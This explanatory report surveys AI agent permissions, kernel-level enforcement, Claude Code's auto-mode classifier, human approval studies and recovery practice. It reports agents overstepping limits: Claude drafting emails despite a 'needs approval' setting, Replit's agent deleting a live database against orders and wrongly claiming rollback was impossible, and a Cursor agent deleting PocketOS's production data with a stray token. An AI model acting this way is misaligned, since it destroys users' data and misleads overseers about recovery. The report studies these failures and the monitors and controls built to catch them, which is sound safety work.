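Zou and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards are too easy to avoid. They compare these safeguards to a software library, which helps only the programs that call it. An agent's developer can forget to call a safety library, and a compromised agent may be able to disable it. An operating system's kernel, the core that controls memory, files and devices, applies its rules to every program.

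Zou and colleagues' main example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of software packages that check tool calls against written policies. The policy engine runs in the same process as the agent and shares its memory, so other code in that process could change the policies or skip the check. Zou and colleagues quote Microsoft's own description of the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

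AgentKernel would control the agent's only routes to its model, tools and stored data. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel would list the files and network addresses the tool may use, then load the list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a technology for running small checking programs there. Any program the tool starts would inherit the list. Zou and colleagues expect such a boundary to give agents more freedom in the end, because an operator could trust the boundary instead of having to predict how an agent will behave before giving it a powerful tool.

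All this depends on the agent having no way around AgentKernel. A saved password or a direct connection to a database would give it one, and Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to prevent that. They also say AgentKernel could run as a library embedded in the agent's own program. That seems to bring back the weakness they criticise in Microsoft's toolkit, unless a separate system holds the credentials.

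A check is mandatory if the agent can't reach the resource without passing it, wherever the check runs. For example, card issuers already run a mandatory check on every payment, outside the agent's operating system.

Zou and colleagues have not yet published full measurements of AgentKernel's speed or its resistance to attack. Their comparison with rival systems is their own, based on public documentation and code. Their argument needs an independent test, and ActPlane provides a partial one.

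#### ActPlane's results

ActPlane also enforces rules in the Linux kernel through eBPF. A privileged program loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent cannot edit these rules, but it can add rules for itself. A sub-agent inherits all its parent's rules and can add more, but it cannot remove or weaken any, so its authority can only shrink.

The rules can depend on earlier events. For example, one rule terminates any attempt to commit code (save it to the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the agent last edited a file. ActPlane also attaches labels to data. A program that reads a password file acquires a label, and the kernel can then block it from connecting to an outside address. This helps when each action is permitted but the combination is harmful, such as reading private customer records and then publishing them on a website.

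Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other methods using 38 rules from 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One violation was an ordinary tool call, one happened inside a script, and one was hidden in a supporting file that looked harmless to run. The researchers replayed all 190 sequences and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. A method succeeded on a violation only if the agent then complied with the rule. A language model judged compliance, and the researchers checked some of its decisions.

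| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs left alone (of 76) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reviews each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The three methods that watch tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of violations. ActPlane detected 77%, or 75% without explanations. Most of the difference came from the scripts and hidden files, and all the systems did about equally well on direct violations. This supports Zou and colleagues' claim that checks above the operating system miss a lot. But Zheng and colleagues built the test around indirect violations because earlier tests had neglected them, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

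The most informative comparison is with the version of ActPlane that enforced the same rules in the same kernel but gave the agent only a generic refusal. The agent then complied after fewer than a third of the violations that ActPlane detected, compared with almost all of them when it received a message such as "run the tests first". Moving the check into the kernel raised the overall score by about five percentage points over the best alternative, and adding the message raised it by another 22. An agent that doesn't understand a refusal may keep trying, which at best wastes time.

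The content of the rules mattered too. ActPlane wrongly interrupted 18 of the 76 compliant runs, and in 17 of those cases the rule was too broad. Making a check mandatory means that even a badly written rule is reliably enforced. Mandatory checks can also enforce mild rules. When a model translated 607 of the projects' policies into ActPlane's language, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent, 29% blocked an action and 5% stopped a program.

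Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal assistant tasks that each called for something unsafe, such as sending out passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, using rules another model had written from the task descriptions alone. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, a file's content or a change inside another service, none of which ActPlane could detect. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

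ActPlane caused only a small slowdown. With 32 rules, it slowed the replay of a coding agent's actions by 1.9%, and on the heavier job of building the Linux kernel, the slowdown stayed below 8.4% even with 100 rules. However, Zou and colleagues note that eBPF is a Linux technology with limited availability on macOS and Windows. On most office laptops, a similar layer would need another mechanism, which gives Apple and Microsoft considerable influence over what outside developers can enforce.

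### What users can actually control

AgentKernel and ActPlane mostly concern rules set by developers and organisations. Michael and Roesner instead asked how much say the user has. In their example, a rule that an agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines would frustrate someone who uses a small specialist travel service, and be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. A platform that applies one rule to everybody will get it wrong for some people.

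A survey of 21 proposed permission systems from 2024 to 2026, most of them academic, found three common aims. Twelve tried to reduce users' work, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what they would want. Eleven expressed their rules in a formal language. Twelve enforced rules deterministically, meaning that the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer, which a language model can't guarantee. None of the 21 did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and only one treated the agent's provider as a possible threat.

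Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They created test accounts, connected services such as Gmail, asked the agents to do simple tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw the permissions.

Most of the products relied on approval prompts, which people tire of. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. But its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

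Most surprisingly, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking even when its "needs approval" setting was on, and its log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic on 2 July. The user could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool.

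The user had chosen a policy, but the platform's own software had decided when it applied. Admittedly, a draft is harmless compared with a sent email, and asking an agent to write one implies some consent. Codex had a similar automatic reviewer with a visible switch, off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session at once.

In Claude Cowork, once a user had allowed a session to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but it still applied when someone reopened the old session. A task-scoped permission, which should end with the task, could therefore last indefinitely.

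These are closed products, so Michael and Roesner could observe only what the agents did, and companies update them often.

### Microsoft's new controls

Microsoft is now building the intersection rule into its identity system. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced new controls on 19 October 2026. Dynamic Permissions is the closest to the rule. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, it gives an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it, within organisation-wide policies. The agent cannot obtain authority that its user lacks.

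Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that an agent starts with no standing permissions. An agent that analyses accounting documents would receive access to those documents rather than to everything its user can open, while the user's own access stays the same.

The announcement covered features at different stages, and some related ones came earlier:

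| Feature | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Gives an agent its own identity | In use by 2026, when Compass Security tested it |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Run an agent in isolation, with limited access to files and the network | Released: Microsoft announced general availability in early October 2026 |
| Dynamic Permissions | Grants and removes authority task by task | In preview by 17 November 2026 |
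| Automated management of agent identities | Creates, changes and removes identities | Public preview |
| Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Reduce an agent's access when its risk appears to rise | Announced in October 2026 |

The date for Dynamic Permissions comes from *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, a guide on Bradley's own website (2026). The guide includes the settings for separation of duties, which normally stop one party from holding two powers that are dangerous together, such as submitting an expense claim and approving it. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* is the source for the automated management of identities.

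Microsoft is also extending these controls to agents whose makers never connected them to its systems. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's security software will recognise 60 types of agent running on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex, and that a company can then give each one an identity, record an owner and apply policies to it. An application maker's agent may therefore be subject to permissions the maker did not design, because the customer's administrators choose the policies and apply them with Microsoft's tools.

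Somebody still has to work out which permissions a task needs. If the agent gets more than that, a prompt injection can use the extra ones. An agent with too few has to stop partway through the job and ask the user for another approval.

Dynamic Agent Risk is meant to handle risks that the initial permissions don't cover. It combines signals from the agent's identity, data, network and behaviour to estimate whether the agent is drifting from what its user or organisation intended. In Microsoft's example, an agent processing expenses encounters suspicious instructions in a document and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

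Comparing €280 with a limit of €300 always gives the same answer, but estimating whether an agent has drifted from its user's intentions can give different answers. A mistaken estimate could cause an agent to lose its permissions during legitimate work.

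## Who checks an agent's actions while it works?

Oversight gives a person or another piece of software a chance to catch problems that permissions don't prevent. For example, the payment for the hotel in the wrong Cambridge passes every check on amount, identity and authority, but a traveller who looked at the booking before the agent paid might notice that the room is in Massachusetts. Oversight takes four main forms, and many products combine them.

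| Form of oversight | Who supplies the mechanism | Who decides which actions need attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The maker of the harness | The maker, through default settings that the user or employer can often change |
| Approval of a plan | The maker of the harness | The user, but only from the steps the agent lists |
| Automated review, with escalation to a person | The company that runs the action classifier | Mostly that company, through its rules, with changes by the deployer |
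| Review afterwards | Logging and version control systems, often from other companies | The deployer, who chooses what to inspect |

If the traveller on the business trip had to approve each action, she would get separate prompts to let the agent read the calendar, pay for the room and send the itinerary. If she approved a plan instead, she would see one list of steps at the start and could correct "Cambridge, Massachusetts" before the agent acted. But if the hotel then sold out, the agent would have to do something that was not in the plan she approved.

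An action classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks a proposed action, would examine the payment without involving her. It might well allow the payment, since she did ask for a hotel. If she reviewed the agent's work afterwards, she would see the mistake on the itinerary, but it might be too late to cancel.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to rely mainly on users approving each action. Staufer and colleagues recorded that at the end of 2025 it could read a project's files freely but needed the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

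Anthropic attributes part of this to approval fatigue, which resembles the warning fatigue that Felt and colleagues suspected among Android users. The approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is more suggestive, since users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some of that gap must come from the content of the plans, because a programmer may reject a harmless plan that is a clumsy way to build a feature. Still, people do push back when asked about the work as a whole.

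As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

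Their attention was selective. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate their diligence. Their answers still suggest that a few prompts about serious actions would get more attention than constant prompts about every action.

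### From prompts to a classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option that replaces most prompts with an action classifier. At least one customer had already started to build something similar. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It sent each proposed action to a small model, approved the routine ones and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which offered all customers a check like the one Nuro had begun to build for itself.

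In Anthropic's description of the first version, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching a file, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
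3. If that judgement is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. As a result, the agent's explanations can't mislead the classifier, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic tested a version that read everything and found that it was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

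When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the classifier checks the task before the sub-agent starts and the sub-agent's actions after it finishes. Without the first check, the sub-agent's instructions would appear to come from the user.

Anthropic writes the part of the classifier's instructions that explains how to judge what an action does and whether the user authorised it. Customers can change the parts that set which services count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. Customers who keep the defaults adopt Anthropic's policy, which includes more than twenty blocking rules and counts only the project the user is working on as trusted.

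#### How the default spread

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud still had to opt in. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too in the coming month. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation.

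According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, Claude Code version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default on every plan. Administrators can set a different default for their organisation or disable auto mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode's check began inside one coding application and was becoming a service shared by several products.

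### How well does the classifier work?

In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The 17% represents only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

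These rates partly reflect a choice about how often to interrupt people. The quick first judgement alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer needless refusals, and it built that trade-off into the product its customers received.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who approved each action carefully.

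#### People and the classifier on the same commands

By August, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

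The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. Anthropic also reports how often one side blocked a command that the other allowed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a backup, because they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, just 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

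However, the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer whose company's customer database is at risk may read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have refused safe ones.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions using manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The difference is encouraging but could have other causes, since users mostly chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

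Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of all Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

In Trajectory Labs' tests of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models even with permission checks turned off, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the effectiveness of auto mode's classifier. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which could change the comparison.

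#### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the early version of auto mode on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing tasks or deleting unused files. The user's general aim is clear, but the request may be vague about which items to change, and similar items belonging to other people are nearby. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

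The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected items it had no authority to touch, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of these went through because auto mode allows certain kinds of action without consulting the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

The check made little difference to how often the agent finished a task safely. The agent did so 32.8% of the time with auto mode and 29.7% with all permission checks off. A language model judged the individual actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

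#### Why the figures differ

The published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%, depending on what the testers counted as a dangerous action.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share auto mode let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of Claude going too far | 52 | 17% |
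| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 142 | 81.0% |

Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas in AmPermBench the command might be ordinary and the danger lay in whose job or file it affected. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, so they expected more errors than in everyday work. They say that neither of their miss rates can be directly compared with Anthropic's 17%, and that the difference reflects the workload rather than a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier between the early tests and August, which may explain some of the gap.

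The results are compatible because a classifier can be good at recognising destructive commands but poor at judging whether the user meant a command to affect a particular file. Anthropic describes much the same weakness in its account of the early misses, where the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. How often this matters depends on how often people give vague instructions when an agent could affect other people's property, and none of these tests measured that.

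### Passing the decision back to a person

Automated review often leaves the final decision about a risky action to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works for people outside the software industry. The 113 participants each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions, set in a day that included sorting email, an airport trip and wrapping up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

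One group approved or refused every action. A second group worked with an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

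| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but participants still approved nearly half of them, so better detection alone could not have improved the result. Claude Code's auto mode instead refuses risky actions and usually has the agent look for another way. It involves the user only if the agent asks or keeps being refused.

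The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the agent was working, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Every private-information action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They did not know in advance what the agent would try to do, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious option.

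After correction for multiple comparisons, this group still differed significantly from the one that approved every action, but not from the one with automated review. The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system protects them.

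Yan's definition of overreach also includes actions that users might welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some approvals were probably reasonable choices by people who were glad of the extra help. Because the day was imaginary, nobody lost money or privacy through a mistaken approval.

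### Checking the plan or the finished work

Instead of interrupting people all day, an agent can ask for their attention at the start or end of a task. Claude Code's users push back on plans, but a plan can't cover everything. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm some steps along the way rather than only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

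Practitioners mix these methods. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. To review what an agent had done, 74% said they inspected its changes themselves, and 67% said they checked its logs or displayed reasoning.

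Review at the end suits programming because the finished work is usually a set of changes that a colleague can read before anyone uses it. Zhou told Vorwerck that he once started an agent at 10 p.m., and by morning it had produced three sets of changes for review. Nobody could sensibly have approved each action overnight, and approving every action becomes less practical as agents take on longer tasks.

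But moving the review to the end doesn't eliminate fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Reviewers also need a usable record. In the survey, 58% wanted lasting logs of what the agent had done, and 46% wanted to see more clearly which resources it had accessed. A deployer can choose what to inspect only from what the harness or platform has recorded. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals.

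### What deployers still have to choose

The supplier of an agent can build the prompts, the classifier and the stop button, but it doesn't know how much harm a mistake would do to a particular customer. Deployers therefore still have to choose which forms of oversight to combine and which actions a person must see, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible those actions are. For example, even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

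The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic presumably chose because they like the product, have all adjusted it:

- Engineers at Nuro completely forbid the most dangerous commands, such as mass deletions. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.
- Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.
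- Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, has told auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

These choices depend on information that a classifier with default rules would not have, such as how a colleague would feel about receiving a message that Claude sent on its own. Accountability has not moved with the mechanism either. Kunsman says of his own position, "you're still responsible for what happens."

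Deployers also have to decide when to relax oversight. A good record on the same kind of task is a reasonable basis for doing so. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 32% said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a preference, because users may be tired or facing a deadline.

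Finally, someone has to be available when the automated check needs human input. If Claude Code is running unattended, with no way to prompt a user, Anthropic's design ends the session once the agent reaches the limit on refusals. The deployer then has to notice that the work has stopped, find out why and decide whether to restart it.

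## Who undoes the damage when an agent goes wrong?

Permissions and oversight both let some mistakes through, and somebody has to deal with the consequences. Suppose the traveller's agent has booked the room in the wrong Cambridge, deleted the original calendar entry and emailed the itinerary to the wrong client. Recovery involves six jobs, and no single party can do them all.

| Job | In the trip example | Who is usually best placed to do it |
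|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the wrong city | The traveller, or the travel application |
| Stopping the agent | The agent makes no more bookings | The operator of the agent runtime |
| Revoking access | The agent's card and email credentials stop working | The credential provider and the identity system |
| Restoring state | The deleted calendar entry comes back | The calendar provider |
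| Compensation | The traveller gets her money back, and someone covers any cancellation fee | The hotel for the refund; contracts and law settle the fee |
| Notification | The right client learns who received the itinerary | The employer |

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate tasks, and doing only one may not be enough. A stopped agent may leave behind a sub-agent that still has a valid credential, and an agent that keeps running after losing one credential may look for another.

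### Undoing an action or offsetting it

A snapshot is a copy of data as it was at one moment. Restoring it returns everything to that moment, including the parts that were fine. If a hotel takes a snapshot at 02:00, an agent corrupts its room prices at 10:00, and staff restore the snapshot at 16:00, the hotel loses 14 hours of bookings along with the bad prices.

A delayed delete can be reversed for a set period before the data is destroyed. It preserves everything that existed at the time of the deletion, so it is usually better than a snapshot if someone notices in time. But it can't restore the corrupted prices, because the agent overwrote them rather than deleting them.

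Some actions can't be reversed, so the best available remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, a refund offsets a payment but doesn't erase it, so the card statement shows both.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out how to organise such actions in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and it may lock the records involved until the transaction ends. A job that runs for hours could therefore hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job, which they called a saga, into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ. Each one finishes and releases its records before the next begins, and each except the last has a compensating transaction, C. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

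- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the job fails after step j

Suppose an agent books a hotel (T₁), buys a train ticket (T₂) and then fails to reserve a meeting room (T₃). If the trip is pointless without the meeting room, the system refunds the ticket (C₂) and cancels the hotel (C₁), in that order.

Compensation may not restore the original state. The hotel may keep a fee, and it may have turned another guest away while the booking stood. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that other users could see the results of a half-finished saga, and their system did not warn those users when it compensated for a step. They also recognised that a compensating transaction could fail and that a person might then have to fix the problem by hand.

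The misdirected itinerary has no good compensating action. The employer can ask the recipient to delete the email, but the recipient may already have read it. Moving the traveller to another hotel would protect her by making the disclosed address useless, but it wouldn't make the old itinerary secret again. It therefore makes sense for an agent to send the email last, after the hotel booking and payment have gone through and someone has checked the recipient.

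In a saga, a programmer writes the steps and the actions that undo them in advance. Nobody can list an agent's steps beforehand, so other parties have to supply what is needed to undo them. A hotel's booking service can offer a cancellation tool alongside its booking tool, and a runtime can record the order of the calls. The application still has to determine whether to cancel the whole trip or look for another meeting room. Somebody also needs the authority to undo the steps, because a task-scoped permission to pay for one room doesn't cover cancelling it a week later.

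### What a checkpoint can restore

Coding agents have some of the best recovery tools, largely because they mostly change files. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which save the code before each of the agent's edits so that the user can go back to it. Anthropic said the checkpoints covered Claude's edits but not shell commands or the user's own edits, and recommended using version control as well. If the agent edits a settings file and then runs a command that deletes a cloud database, going back to the checkpoint restores the settings file but not the database.

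Replit, whose platform both writes and hosts software, can restore more. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Within days, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also mentioned Replit's existing one-click restore from backups.

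Replit's main change was therefore preventive. Its recovery system had worked, but the agent that caused the damage also gave the customer wrong information about recovery. A person in that position needs a restore button and instructions that don't depend on the agent.

Replit could also restore the database because Replit hosted it. The maker of a coding agent often doesn't control the systems the agent changes, and in those cases recovery depends on another company.

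### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, placed it on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April. Some outlets got the date wrong, including Cyber Security News, whose *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.

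#### The founder's account

Crane published his account on the Saturday, while he was still trying to get the data back. According to him, the incident went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage.
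3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete data.
4. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway did not ask for confirmation.
5. The production database and its volume backups disappeared. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

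Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to the newest backup Crane could restore, which was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. He expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out.

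Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what he called a confession, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its safety instructions. The guess is plausible, but the record of the command is better evidence, because a model produces such an explanation after the event and it may not reflect what led to the action.

#### Railway's account

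After Railway had recovered the data, Abdelwahab gave the company's version in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agreed with Crane about the token, the command and the lack of any way to undo it, but their accounts differ on other points.

| Question | Crane, during the outage | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Did narrower tokens exist? | No, every token had full power | Yes, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious |
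| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |
| Was the data recoverable? | Unknown after 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). At that point, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

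Abdelwahab did not say which copy Railway used, so it is unclear whether the ordinary backups would have been enough. PocketOS's recovery depended on copies it could not see and on staff at another company. Crane wanted hosting companies to publicly commit to how quickly they would recover data. With such a commitment, a customer could at least decide on the first evening whether to wait or start rebuilding by hand.

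#### What Railway changed

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing the service, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups.

Amazon's 2018 default against public buckets left a similar gap, because it didn't cover buckets that programs created. Both companies first protected the route that people normally used. This made some sense when the programs were scripts that an engineer had written and tested, but agents often use the same route as those scripts. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent's understanding of its task can drift, and that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake, sometimes making matters worse as it tries to fix it. This is the impression of a hosting company, Railway,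 which has an interest in blaming agents, but the PocketOS deletion fits it.

A platform can fix this sort of gap for everyone at once. Railway's customers got the longer delay without installing anything, and Cursor did not have to change its agent. Some of Railway's customers also took their own precautions. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one customer described adding a template to a project to supplement the standard volume backups.

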